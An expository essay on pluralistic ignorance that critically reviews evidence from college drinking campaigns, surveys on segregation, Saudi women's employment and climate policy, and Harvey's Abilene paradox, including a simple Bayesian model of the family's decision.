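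Random assignment deals with that objection, and William DeJong and colleagues used it in two trials. In the first, published in 2006 and covering 18 colleges, students at colleges with campaigns ended up drinking less and giving lower estimates of their peers' drinking than students at the other colleges. The change in estimates accounted statistically for part of the difference in drinking. The second trial, published in 2009 and covering 14 colleges, did not reproduce the effect on drinking. DeJong and colleagues suggested that the colleges in the second trial had more bars and shops selling alcohol nearby, which might have counteracted the campaigns. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. With so few colleges in each trial, chance could also explain much of the difference between the results.

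A message can also go to one student at a time. *Cognitive-Affective Change Mechanisms in Personalized Normative Feedback* describes how this works for a heavier drinker. She reports how much she drinks and how much she thinks other students drink, then learns that they drink less than she does and less than she thought. A web page can do this in a few minutes, and researchers can easily assign students to it at random.

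Foxcroft and colleagues (2015) reviewed 70 trials of such feedback and other social norms programs for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical and public health evidence, and pooled results from 63 of them. Four months or more after the programs, students who had received the information drank about 0.9 fewer drinks a week than those who had not, from a baseline of 13.7. The difference was 0.08 of a standard deviation, roughly a quarter of the standardized effect that Schroeder and Prentice reported. Foxcroft and colleagues judged the effects too small to matter for policy and could not rule out bias as their cause. A university might still want a small reduction if a web page costs almost nothing. But if misperception were one of the main reasons students drink, correcting it should have reduced drinking more.

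### How far the campaigns change beliefs

A campaign can't test the theory unless it first changes what students believe about their peers. These beliefs can change. The gap in comfort ratings at Princeton narrowed within months in both versions of the 1998 trial, and Wardwell found that a six-day hiking trip for new students, which included a lot of conversation about their expectations of college, helped correct their misperceptions about alcohol. Posters seem to change such beliefs less than the trial or the trip did.

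*An exploratory cluster randomised trial of a university halls of residence based* social norms campaign for first-year students suggests that such campaigns may do little to change what students believe about their peers' drinking. On a scale of how much they thought their peers approved of drinking, students in halls with the campaign averaged 9.8 and those in the other halls 10.5. Their average estimates of weekly consumption hardly differed. Among students who had seen the materials, 29 percent thought that normal drinking was in the harmful range, compared with 41 percent of those who had not. The campaign may not have caused this difference, because the researchers randomly assigned halls, not individual exposure, and the students who noticed the posters may already have differed from the rest.

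More recently, a campaign at the University of Antwerp had a similarly modest result. *Process and outcome evaluation of a social norms approach intervention* compares its students with those at Ghent University, the control, in 2021 and 2023. In Antwerp, students' median estimate of how much an ordinary student drinks stayed at 8 glasses a week. In Ghent, it rose from 8 to 10. The campaign may have prevented a rise in Antwerp, but with only one university in each group, anything else that changed in Ghent could explain the difference. The pandemic was still disrupting student life in 2021, so estimates could well have risen as parties returned. The statistical model, which included the campaign and several characteristics of the students, explained less than 1 percent of the variation in their estimates.

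The usual summary, that perceptions are easy to shift while drinking hardly changes, is therefore only partly right. Conversation and personal feedback shift perceptions better than posters do, and a campaign that barely changes beliefs is weak evidence of what would happen if they did change. Trials of personal feedback are a fairer test because each student sees her own guess next to the real figure.

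### Why the drinking changes so little

Students may like drinking more than their answers about comfort suggest. The moderate statement that most of them chose in 1986 allowed for getting drunk now and then, and the new students at Princeton placed themselves on the comfortable side of the scale. Someone who drinks because she enjoys it has no reason to stop when she learns that others have doubts. Schroeder and Prentice accepted this, and expected some students who knew about pluralistic ignorance to keep drinking too much, though no longer to win approval. If so, correcting the misperception helps only students who drink more than they want to because of others. The small average effects suggest that there are few such students, or that they have only a drink or two more than they want.

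Another possibility is that students do not believe the message. They can compare a poster about moderate drinking with what they saw on Friday night, when the loudest drinkers were the easiest to notice. They may also suspect that people understate their drinking in surveys, as they perhaps did themselves. This would explain campaigns that fail to change estimates. It could also explain some that do change them, since a student can repeat a poster's figure on a questionnaire without believing it. Disbelief is a less convincing explanation for the programs that changed estimates and produced a small fall in drinking, unless most of the students were only repeating what they had read.

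Misperception may also never have been a main cause of the drinking. Schroeder and Prentice noted in 1998 that few of the studies linking students' drinking to their view of their peers had addressed causation. Students have many other reasons to drink, including that alcohol is easy to get and is part of making friends. Schroeder and Prentice cite research in which students who binged about as often as was normal on their campus had closer relationships with their peers than those who binged more or less often. Such students benefit from joining in, whether or not they have judged their friends' views correctly.

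The last of these explanations fits the randomized evidence best, and the first helps to explain it. Students do misjudge one another, and the trials suggest that this makes them drink slightly more. The trials do not support the stronger claim that drinking would fall sharply if students knew what their peers thought.

The campaigns were an inexact test of Prentice and Miller's proposal, because most of them told students how much others drink, whereas the Princeton studies concerned how others feel about drinking. A student can learn that the typical student has four drinks at a party and still believe that everyone would think her dull for having one. Personal feedback also reaches each student separately, like the email to each worker in the office. In the 1998 trial, students heard about the misperception in the same room as the people they would be drinking with, which brought it closer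 to common knowledge. That might be why drinking changed when the average estimates did not, though the result is fragile and may not need a special explanation. A stronger trial would give students the same facts about their peers' attitudes, some in private and others in front of the people they live with, and compare how much each group drinks.

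## Other unpopular practices, and whether surveys find what people want

Correcting students' misperceptions reduces their drinking only slightly. Researchers have reported similar misperceptions on issues where more is at stake, including racial segregation in the United States, limits on women's work in Saudi Arabia and slow action on climate change. In each case, most people said they favored change and underestimated how many others did. But surveys can mismeasure what people want, what they think others want, or both.

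### White Americans and segregation

By 1970, about three quarters of white Americans told pollsters that Black and white students should go to the same schools, up from less than a third in 1942. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman asked whether white people had noticed this change. Using data from 1968, he found that most of them substantially overestimated how many other whites supported segregation. According to Sniderman and Tetlock's *Symbolic Racism* (1986), only a minority of Americans favored strict segregation, but people often overestimated the number who did by a factor of two or more.

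*A century of pluralistic ignorance* offers one explanation of why discrimination declined more slowly than prejudice. White people who had privately stopped supporting segregation went along with it because they thought most other whites still wanted it. Sniderman and Tetlock add that whites who favored segregation also missed the change and still believed they were the majority.

O'Gorman's data can't show that the misperception kept segregation going, since nobody corrected it to see what would happen. Older evidence suggests that some white people felt constrained by others. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma*, published in 1944, describes conversations with many white Americans who said they would act differently if "public opinion" did not react. They also said they favored changes in race relations that they were not themselves prepared to live by. They claim a private preference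 that differs from their behavior in the first remark, and an outcome preference that differs from their conditional preference in the second. However, blaming public opinion is a convenient way to excuse one's own conduct, so these people may have been less reluctant than they sounded.

All of these figures also leave out Black Americans, whom segregation harmed. If the group includes everyone who lived under segregation, opposition was wider than any survey of white people could show.

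### Saudi husbands and working wives

In Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly had the final say over whether their wives took a job, researchers did correct the misperception. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an October 2017 experiment with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. They answered questions anonymously on their phones.

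Of these men, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others in his session had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low. The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers called the men and got usable answers from about three quarters of them.

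| Outcome | Men who did not see the figure | Men who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of support among neighbors | 43.9% | 56.6% |

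The difference in employment is small enough to be due to chance, and the study had too few participants to detect a modest effect on it. The other differences are statistically significant, although the interview figures represent only two wives in one group and eleven in the other. The later answers also came from the husbands, and a man who had learned that other men approved of working wives might have been more willing to mention that his own wife was looking for a job.

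A second experiment measured women's own behavior instead of relying on husbands' reports. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making survey calls from home and interviewing people in malls for 20 percent more pay. It first told a randomly chosen part of the group that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey had agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall job from 18 to 33 percent. Company records show that the share who turned up to do it rose from 15 to 26 percent.

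These effects are much larger than those of the drinking campaigns, even though each man in Riyadh saw the figure privately, on his own phone. Maria can leave at six only if others leave too, but a husband who fears his neighbors' disapproval needs to know only that most of them approve of wives working, and they don't have to send their own wives to work on the same day. Private information may therefore be enough when people wrongly expect disapproval, but not when each person can act safely only if others do too.

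The sign-up results also fit this explanation. Among men who had not overestimated support, seeing the figure raised sign-ups from 21 to 34 percent. Among those who had overestimated it, sign-ups were 31 percent without the figure and 28 percent with it. The contrast is suggestive, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

### Support for action on climate change

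Climate policy differs from the other two cases because governments make it, and citizens mostly contribute by speaking up or keeping quiet. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 6,119 Americans about climate concern and several policies, including a carbon tax and a national shift to renewable electricity. Between 66 and 80 percent of Americans supported the policies or were concerned, but respondents guessed 37 to 43 percent on average. Depending on the question, 80 to 90 percent of people guessed too low. In Scientific American's *Climate Change Actions Are Far More Popular Than People in U.S. Realize*, Sparkman gives the example of building renewable energy projects on public land. About 80 percent of Americans supported it, but people thought only 43 percent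 did.

Sparkman and colleagues found that people in every demographic category they examined mistook this majority for a minority. Conservatives underestimated support the most. People who consumed conservative news or lived among conservatives also made larger errors, whatever their own politics. In Princeton Engineering's *Fighting climate change is wildly popular but most Americans don't know that*, the researchers acknowledged that these differences do not explain why nearly everyone makes the mistake.

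The misperception also exists outside the United States. In 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They estimated that 69 percent of people worldwide would give one percent of their household income each month to fight global warming, but respondents on average thought only 43 percent of people in their own country would. The question at least included a cost, but respondents didn't have to pay it.

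A public campaign to correct such beliefs can meet opposition, which the Saudi researchers did not face in a hotel conference room. Lewandowsky and van der Linden (2022), in *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments*, point out that well-funded opponents of climate policy can answer any campaign with messages of their own. People who are sure that most others disagree with them may also distrust a message to the contrary.

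### The pattern across studies

These cases are part of a much larger literature. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) combined studies with more than a million observations of 434 perceptions. The Becker Friedman Institute counts 79 papers in the analysis, spanning 20 years. Misperceptions were widespread and asymmetric, meaning that most people's errors on a given question were on the same side of the truth. Errors were much larger when people judged a group they didn't belong to, and people's guesses tended to lean toward their own attitudes.

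Researchers can usually correct these beliefs, but Bursztyn and Yang report that the corrections only sometimes meaningfully change behavior, and often only immediately afterwards. The job applications in Riyadh months after the correction are therefore encouraging but unusual. The review also can't show how common misperception is across all topics, because researchers tend to choose questions on which they expect people to be wrong.

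### Giving the approved answer

A man in Riyadh who opposes letting women work might tell researchers that he supports it because he thinks they want to hear that, and then report truthfully that many of his neighbors oppose it. If enough men did this, the survey would show a large gap between the men's stated views and their guesses about their neighbors, even though the guesses were right.

To guard against this, Bursztyn and colleagues collected answers anonymously, placed the questions about women among others on the minimum wage and unemployment insurance, and had no Western non-Arabs present. They also ran a national online survey of about 1,500 married men, half of whom answered through a list experiment, which measures how common an opinion is without revealing who holds it. People in one group read three statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group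 does the same with a fourth, sensitive statement added. If the first group agreed with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.7, the difference of 0.8 would mean that 80 percent agreed with the sensitive statement.

Those averages are invented, but the actual list experiment estimated support for women working at 80 percent, compared with 82 percent when men answered directly. The method is imperfect because a man who agrees with none of the four statements reveals his opinion by answering "zero", and a man who wants to please the researchers can add one to his count. List experiments are also less precise than direct questions, so this one could have missed a few points of exaggeration. But exaggeration would have to be about 25 points to explain the whole gap, and nothing in the results suggests it was that large.

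The guesses were almost the same when the researchers asked about other men's true opinions instead of their answers, so the low guesses probably don't reflect an expectation that other men would hide their support from the researchers. It also isn't clear which way pressure would push a man's own answer. If he thought his neighbors opposed working women and might learn what he had said, he would have had a reason to hide his support, and true support would then be higher than 87 percent.

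The evidence on segregation is weaker here because O'Gorman had no comparable check. White Americans who favored segregation may have known by 1968 that educated interviewers disapproved. Sniderman and Tetlock doubt that many of them hid their views. They argue that many bigots were not ashamed because they thought their views simply described the facts. This is plausible for committed segregationists, who also believed that most people agreed with them, but less convincing for people who were mildly uncomfortable with integration and could tell which answer the interviewer would prefer.

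### Guesses that drift toward the middle

Even if everyone answers a survey honestly, people may underestimate support for a policy without anyone having hidden an opinion or misread other people's behavior. Someone who has little idea how many of her neighbors support the policy will tend to avoid extreme numbers. If true support is 80 percent and people's guesses fall halfway between the truth and 50 percent, the average guess is 65 percent, which is 15 points too low. By the same rule, people would guess 35 percent for a view held by 20 percent, which is 15 points too high.

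David Landy, Brian Guay and their colleagues have argued that this tendency explains much of the error in people's estimates of population groups. People overestimate the size of small groups, such as immigrants, and underestimate that of large ones. They make similar errors about groups that have nothing to do with politics, although political commentators often blame prejudice or the news. In Landy and Guay's account, people combine the little they know about a particular group with a general expectation of how large such groups are, and they rely more on the expectation when they know less.

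This tendency could explain much of the evidence on segregation. Under the halfway rule, people would at least double their estimate of support for any view held by a sixth of the population or less. The rule could also explain why supporters of segregation overestimated how many people agreed with them and opponents underestimated it, since both sides could have made the same guess. If 20 percent of whites favored segregation and everyone guessed 35 percent, supporters would think they had more company than they did, and opponents would think they had less.

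The share of people who guess too low is also a poor measure of misperception. If the men in Riyadh had picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random, about 87 percent of them would have underestimated a true figure of 87 percent, because most of the range lies below it. Only 72 percent actually did. The average guess is more informative, and the table below compares it with the halfway rule.

| Group and question | Actual support | Halfway rule | Average guess |
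|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the Riyadh sessions, on women working | 87% | 69% | 63% |
| Saudi men nationally, 2018, on the same question | 82% | 66% | about 57% |
| Saudi men who very rarely discussed it, 2020 | 84% | 67% | about 44% |
| Americans, on renewable energy on public land | 80% | 65% | 43% |

A drift toward 50 percent could explain the first two rows, if the men's guesses drifted somewhat further than the halfway rule assumes. It cannot explain the last two, because however little people know, such a drift cannot take their average guess below 50 percent when the true figure is above it.

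However, people's guesses may drift toward a figure other than 50 percent. An American who expects a typical policy to have 35 percent support, and moves only a fifth of the way toward the true 80 percent, will guess 44 percent, close to the observed 43. She may have learned this expectation from years of news about close votes and failed bills, and it could be wrong for climate policy even if she hasn't misread any particular person's behavior.

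The number of possible answers also matters. In the Australian climate study, those who blamed humans for climate change were more than half of the sample but thought only 40 percent of people agreed with them, according to Lewandowsky and van der Linden. Someone who knew only that there were three opinions (humans cause it, nature causes it, or it isn't happening) would put each at about 33 percent. A guess of 40 percent lies between that figure and the truth, so uncertainty is enough to explain it. Uncertainty can't explain the error of those who denied that the climate was changing. They were just over 5 percent of the sample but put their share at more than 40 percent, which is above both the truth and an uninformed guess.

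To separate drift from real misperception, researchers would have to ask the same people to estimate many proportions whose true values are known. Some should concern ordinary facts that nobody has a reason to hide, such as the share of households that own a dog. These answers would show how far each person's guesses usually drift and toward what number. A guess about a social norm would be evidence of misperception only to the extent that it was further off than that person's usual drift would explain.

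The researchers should also ask about proposals with little support. Americans will underestimate support for a radical climate policy that only 20 percent favor if they think their country is more conservative than it is, but overestimate it if their guesses merely drift toward the middle. PsyPost's *Americans vastly underestimate public support for diversity and inclusion* reports that people underestimated agreement with statements in favor of diversity and overestimated agreement with statements against it. Both explanations predict this, so opposite statements about one topic can't distinguish them. *Misperceived Norms About Diversity and Inclusion* (Isenberg, 2023) reports evidence against a different explanation, that Americans estimate high support for whatever position they read, but this doesn't rule out drift toward the middle.

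Another useful question is how sure people are of their guesses. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, O'Gorman held that a group in pluralistic ignorance is "confidently mistaken" about where it stands, rather than unsure. In Riyadh, the men with more accurate guesses were more confident, and so were those who knew more people in the room. At least some of the large errors therefore came from men who knew they were guessing. By O'Gorman's standard, those men were closer to uninformed than to pluralistically ignorant.

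Drift alone does not easily explain why people with different opinions guess differently, since both camps would give the same guess if everyone were equally uncertain and had the same information. Saudi men who supported women working guessed on average that 18.7 of the other men in the room agreed with the statement, while opponents guessed 13.4. In the United States, Fornaro (2025) found that people underestimated public support for abortion access after the Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to it, and that those who called themselves "pro-life" accounted for most of the error. People may be judging others by themselves, or by friends who think as they do.

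In a 2020 survey of 703 Saudi men by Bursztyn and colleagues, 59 percent said that their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Men who discussed it very often underestimated other men's support by 4 percentage points on average, while those who discussed it very rarely underestimated it by 40. Silence may cause the error, or men who expect disapproval may avoid the subject. The men who discussed it least guessed that well below 50 percent of other men were in favor, so many of them probably had some reason besides the silence to think that other men were against it, such as seeing very few wives go out to work.

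Some of each published gap is therefore probably ordinary uncertainty, and the gap alone doesn't show how much. The distinction between uncertainty and error matters less for judging whether a correction works, because a husband who is unsure of his neighbors has as much reason to be careful as one who is confidently wrong. In Riyadh, the more the figure raised men's estimates, the more often they signed up. But a researcher who claims that people misread each other's behavior needs more evidence than the size of the gap.

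### Agreeing with a statement and wanting a change

The 87 percent in Riyadh agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but a man can sincerely support that right without wanting his own wife to use it. The researchers worded the question to measure support for the right, not opinions about when women should use it. Offered the choice between the job service and $5, about three quarters of the men who had not seen the true figure took the $5, as did about two thirds of those who had. Some had practical reasons, since about two thirds of the wives already had a job, usually one they did from home.

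The women's choices are also hard to interpret. Even after learning what most men thought, about two thirds of the women in the recruitment experiment did not choose the better-paid job in the malls. The company had found them through an earlier offer of telephone work from home, so many of them may have preferred to work from home. Others may have had children to look after, or husbands who were not among the 82 percent. The experiment shows that beliefs about men's opinions kept some women at home, but not how many would work outside the home if disapproval disappeared.

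Answers can also change with the details a question includes. Southern Changes' *Prejudices and Hopes* reports an American survey in which 44 percent favored reserving college places for Black students. When the question also described what would happen without such a measure, support rose to 65 percent. Neither figure is a truer measure of people's attitudes, because they were answering two different questions, and many had probably not thought about either before.

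Sniderman and Tetlock argue that many white Americans opposed government help for Black people because they believed people should rely on themselves, and that they might have opposed similar help for women for the same reason. So even if prejudice disappeared completely, much of the opposition to government efforts at racial equality would probably remain. A white respondent in 1970 could reject both strict segregation and most of what the government might do to end it. The outcome he preferred might have been a country without segregation laws in which his own neighborhood stayed as it was.

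The same uncertainty applies to climate policy. People who favor renewable energy in a survey do not have to accept higher bills or a wind farm near their house. Andre and colleagues' question about one percent of income is better because it includes a price, but respondents can still say yes without paying it.

How people act when their beliefs about others change is better evidence of what they want than their survey answers. In Riyadh, the information raised sign-ups about as much among men who had already said they supported women's work as among all the men. These men had probably not changed their own minds, and their support was strong enough to act on once they expected less disapproval. But sign-ups rose by only about nine percentage points. The experiment can't show whether the rest of the 87 percent who said they supported women's work supported it only weakly or had wives who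 already had the jobs they wanted.

As with student drinking, a survey would need separate questions about private and outcome preferences to find out what people want. In Riyadh, it should also question husbands and wives separately, because wives may want a practice that husbands would drop, or the reverse.

### Coming to like what one has long done

The practice itself may also shape the answers people give. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term adaptive preferences for desires that people adjust to what is available to them, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If this happens often, surveys will tend to make old practices look more popular than they would be among people who had grown up with a real choice.

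People may also adopt an opinion that they wrongly attribute to the majority, and Lewandowsky and van der Linden worry that support for climate action could erode in this way. At Princeton, men's attitudes toward drinking moved toward the supposed majority view in one study but barely moved in another. Women who have lived with footbinding or genital cutting may defend it, but they may also have strong reasons not to criticize it in front of a stranger.

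There is little sign that Saudi men came to favor the practice of wives not working outside the home. Bursztyn and colleagues compare their results with those of the Arab Barometer, a regional opinion survey, which found in 2010 and 2011 that 79 percent of Saudi men aged 18 to 35 thought a married woman could work outside the home if she wished. In 2018, on a slightly different question, 82 percent of young married men agreed, although only 4 percent had a wife who worked outside the home. In the earlier survey, support was slightly lower among men over 35, at 74 percent. These men had lived with the practice longer, but they had also grown up in a different period, so the difference may have nothing to do with habit.

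Asking people again after they have lived with the alternative would be more informative. In Riyadh, every man whose wife already worked outside the home supported women's right to do so, but most had probably supported it beforehand. A better test would be to ask both spouses, a year after the wife found work because of the experiment, whether they would choose to go back. If they would, their attachment to the old arrangement was more than a habit of making do. Otherwise, any earlier liking for it probably depended on having no practical alternative.

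## The Abilene paradox: a decision everyone supports aloud and opposes in private

The practices in these surveys had lasted for years, but one short conversation can also lead a group to do something that none of its members wants. In *The Abilene Paradox* (1974), Jerry Harvey, a professor of management science at George Washington University, gives an example from his own family.

One Sunday in July, Harvey, his wife and her parents were playing dominoes in Coleman, Texas. It was 104 degrees Fahrenheit, but they had a fan and cold lemonade. His father-in-law suggested driving to Abilene, 53 miles away, to eat at a cafeteria. Harvey's wife said it sounded like a great idea. Harvey dreaded the drive in a car without air conditioning, but he said it sounded good to him too, and that he just hoped her mother wanted to go. Her mother said of course she did.

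Four hours later they were back, hot, dusty and badly fed. Harvey broke the silence by calling it a great trip. His mother-in-law answered that she would rather have stayed at home and had gone only because the other three were so enthusiastic. Harvey and his wife each said they had gone to please the others. His father-in-law said he had never wanted to go either, and had suggested the trip in case his visitors were bored.

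The Abilene paradox is Harvey's name for a group decision like this one, which each member supports aloud and opposes in private.

### Harvey's theory

Harvey lists six symptoms of the paradox. Members privately agree about their situation, and they privately agree about what to do. They then tell one another something different from what they think. Relying on this false information, they make a decision that none of them wants. When it turns out badly, they become frustrated and blame one another or their superiors. If they never find out that they had agreed, the cycle repeats and gets worse. Harvey's family avoided this last stage because they learned what had happened when they argued at home.

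Harvey concludes that mismanaged agreement harms organizations more than mismanaged conflict does, and calls it the most pressing issue they face. He does not support this ranking with a count of failed decisions. The claim is also hard to test, because he classes the quarrels that follow a bad decision as "phony conflict", a symptom of hidden agreement. An organization full of quarrels could therefore be another example of the paradox rather than evidence against his claim.

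Harvey attributes people's failure to act on their own judgment partly to what he calls action anxiety, the intense anxiety they feel when they think about doing what they believe is right. Negative fantasies, such as losing their job or being called disloyal by colleagues, feed this anxiety and give them an excuse to do nothing. Harvey accepts that people do sometimes lose their jobs for objecting, but he thinks they should ask how likely this is, not only whether it could happen. He believes the underlying cause is a fear of separation from other people. Going along with the group tends to bring about that separation, because a failed project leads to dismissals and mutual suspicion.

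This explanation does not fit the family very well, because by their own account they went mostly out of kindness, and only the mother-in-law complained of pressure. It fits Harvey's business example better. At a small industrial company he calls Ozyx, the president, the vice-president for research and the research manager each told a consultant in private that an expensive research project would fail because the technology it needed was not available. Each also thought continuing could ruin the company, but none had told the other two. The president worried that the vice-president might quit or that his ulcer would get worse. The vice-president expected to be fired if he questioned the project. The research manager thought both his superiors were committed to it, so he slanted his progress reports to sound positive.

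At the budget meeting they praised the project and voted unanimously to continue it for another year. They faced the issue about eight months later, when it was nearly too late. The company failed to meet a payroll and went through two years of cutbacks. According to Harvey, the three men had voiced their doubts while the project was still running, which makes this a better example than the car trip, though readers have only his account of it.

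Harvey also applies the theory to Watergate, using testimony officials gave to the Senate in 1973. Jeb Magruder testified that he thought he, John Dean and John Mitchell had all been appalled by the plan that included the bugging. Herbert Porter said he had "kind of drifted along" with the campaign's dirty tricks because he feared not being a team player. The testimony supports the theory only in part. According to Magruder, Mitchell had indicated that the project was not acceptable, so his opposition was hardly hidden, and he later approved it after they had come to think the information could be useful. This sounds more like men overcoming their doubts than hiding a shared objection. The officials also testified after the scandal had broken, when each had good reason to say he had never liked the plan.

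### How four sensible people end up in the car

The family could have made the trip without anyone being especially anxious or foolish, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that each person values the trip at −2 and staying at home at 0, and that any objection stops the trip. The objector loses 3 if the others wanted to go, because they will be disappointed and may resent the objection, and loses nothing if they didn't.

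Let q be the probability one person assigns to the others wanting to go. Someone who objects then loses 3q on average, while someone who goes along loses 2 if nobody else stops the trip. Going along is therefore better when q is above 2/3.

Suppose each person starts with q, the probability that the others want to go, at 1/2. If the others want to go, whoever speaks always says yes. If they don't, that person still says yes half the time, out of politeness. By Bayes' rule, hearing one "sounds good" raises q to 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3, and hearing two raises it to 1/(1 + 1/4), or 4/5.

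| Times a person has heard yes | Chance that the others want to go | Average cost of objecting | Cost of going along |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Once | 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| Twice | 4/5 | 2.4 | 2 |

If the father-in-law's suggestion counts as the first yes, both choices carry the same average loss for his daughter. But two people have yet to speak, which gives her a further reason to go along. If the family doesn't want to go and each of those two objects half the time, at least one will object in three cases out of four. She puts the chance of an unwilling family at 1/3, so she expects someone else to stop the trip with probability 1/4. That lowers the average loss from going along from 2 to 1.5. When Harvey said he just hoped her mother wanted to go, he seems to have been hoping in the same way that someone else would object.

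Harvey has heard yes twice, so going along is better for him even if nobody objects after him. His mother-in-law has heard it three times. If she reasons carefully, she will ignore Harvey's answer, since he would have said yes after the first two whatever he wanted. Her estimate is still 4/5, so she says yes too. The calculation does not explain why the father-in-law suggested the trip. He must already have thought his visitors would probably enjoy it.

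Harvey thinks that people in this position confuse risk with certainty, because they accept a sure loss to avoid a merely possible one. In the calculation, though, accepting the sure loss is sensible, since a certain loss of 2 is better than a four-in-five chance of losing 3. The mistake is to assume that an unwilling person says yes only half the time. All four members of the real family said yes unwillingly, if their later accounts are true. If each of them had put the figure at 90 percent, hearing yes twice would have raised q only to 0.55, and Harvey should have objected. He knew how easily he had said yes himself, but like the silent students in the classroom experiments, he took other people's behavior more literally than his own.

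The calculation assumes that the others are either all willing or all unwilling, though a real family might be split, and that the drive and the resentment would be as bad for one member as for another. It also assumes that an objection always stops the trip. If an objection worked only half the time, going along would be better once q passed 1/3, because an objector might have to put up with both the resentment and the drive.

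### What could have kept them at home

Suppose the father-in-law had asked everyone to write "go" or "stay" on a slip of paper, with the trip going ahead only if at least three wrote "go". Nobody can then be sure who wrote what, so people have little reason to fear resentment. A single "stay" also can't spoil a trip that the other three want. Each person therefore does best by writing "stay", whatever they believe about the others, and all four vote to stay home and play dominoes.

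A secret ballot removes the fear of objecting, but people may still vote for what they think the others want. If the father-in-law believes his visitors are bored, he may write "go" for their sake. If all four reason this way, they will vote unanimously for a trip that none of them wants. Each person should therefore write down what they would enjoy, rather than what the family ought to do.

Harvey recommends that anyone who suspects the group is about to do something nobody wants call the key people together, admit to having doubts about the plan, and ask where the others stand. He insists on doing this with the whole group present, because private talks with a few people would continue the concealment. The group may cancel the plan within minutes if the suspicion is right, but if it is wrong, a real argument may follow and the person who spoke up may lose their job. Harvey reports that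 people who had spoken up were glad of it, including one who was fired and called it the greatest day of his life. This shows only that they found speaking up satisfying, and people who regretted it may have been less eager to talk about it.

When the journal reprinted the article in 1988, it added two commentaries with more practical advice. Rosabeth Moss Kanter, a Harvard professor of management, divides the paradox into a problem of data (people misjudge what the others think) and a problem of risk (they are unwilling to say what they think themselves). In the calculation, these correspond to q and the penalty of 3. She suggests presenting every proposal as a debate between alternatives and taking turns as devil's advocate, since colleagues won't take an objection personally when it is someone's job to object. She also describes a large company with a conformist tradition where a colleague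 was setting up unattended computer terminals for anonymous comments, which she calls "organizational graffiti". Finally, she proposes building checkpoints into long projects, which might have given the three men at Ozyx a reason to reconsider before eight months had passed.

The other commentator, Arthur Elliott Carlisle of the University of Massachusetts, blames senior managers who let a climate of fear develop. He thinks this had become more dangerous because subordinates were often better trained technically than their bosses, so a company that silenced them lost expertise it needed. He recommends hiring confident people who could easily find work elsewhere, and such people do risk less by objecting. But this would have done little for the family in Coleman, because fear of a superior was not what kept them quiet.

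### Pluralistic ignorance, groupthink and compromise

*Decision-Making Pitfall 3*, from a textbook for managers, calls the Abilene paradox "basically a form of pluralistic ignorance". That is right about the family's beliefs, since each member misjudged the other three in the same direction. But their mistake differs from the one in Maria's office in how it arose and how long it lasted. Maria misread what her colleagues did every evening, while the family in Coleman made a single decision, in which each member misled the others by saying yes. One honest sentence beforehand would probably have kept the family at home, whereas Maria, even after hearing one, would still have to wonder whether her colleagues would leave with her the next day.

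The paradox also resembles groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's 1971 term for the tendency of a close-knit group to seek agreement at the expense of realistic judgment. *Partisan Confidence Model for Group Polarization* (2021) lists an illusion of unanimity and self-censorship among the consequences of groupthink, and the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam among the examples. In groupthink, members come to believe in the group's decision. Asked in confidence just after it was made, they would have defended it, while Harvey's mother-in-law would have said that she would rather stay at home. The distinction is not sharp, because a member who self-censors has not been fully convinced. The same meeting may well include some people who believe in the plan and others who only say they do.

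Harvey goes further, arguing that many of Janis's cases were mismanaged agreement. He thinks people often blame group pressure to excuse their own failure to act. His example is the sheriff in a Western who holds off a lynch mob of several hundred with one pistol. Harvey reasons that the pistol could not stop people who wanted a hanging, so most of the mob must have been glad of an excuse to leave. But each man may want the hanging and still not want to be the first to get shot. One pistol would then be enough to stop them, so their retreat doesn't show what they wanted.

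Janis's theory also has problems. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied 30 teams facing impending crises and found that groupthink symptoms formed two clusters. Teams with more symptoms from one cluster performed better, and the other cluster had no significant relation to performance. Thirty teams is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that a team which seems to agree too readily will decide badly.

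An ordinary compromise can also leave everyone without their first choice. If two of the family had wanted to go to Abilene and two had wanted to stay, they might have settled on a café down the road. But people who compromise already know what the others want, whereas the family would have called off the trip to Abilene if they had known each other's real preferences.

### Tests of the paradox

Most of the evidence for the Abilene paradox is anecdotal, beginning with the trip itself. In an epilogue to the 1988 reprint, Harvey admits that he "cannot prove scientifically" that the paradox occurs. He thought of the story in October 1971, two hours before a talk for which he needed an example of a neurotic organization. He concedes that his in-laws may have wanted to go and then changed their stories because they had such a bad time. He claims to be sure only that he, the driver, didn't want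 to go.

This is a serious weakness, because a sincere report and a revised memory would sound the same. Once the mother-in-law had complained, anyone who admitted to having wanted the trip would have taken the blame. They had said yes out of politeness, and could afterwards have said they never wanted to go for the same reason.

The many letters Harvey received after the article came out have the same problem. Readers told him about couples who had married when they wanted to stay single and congregations that had built churches no member wanted. People are more likely to write about decisions they regret than about a trip they reluctantly agreed to and then enjoyed.

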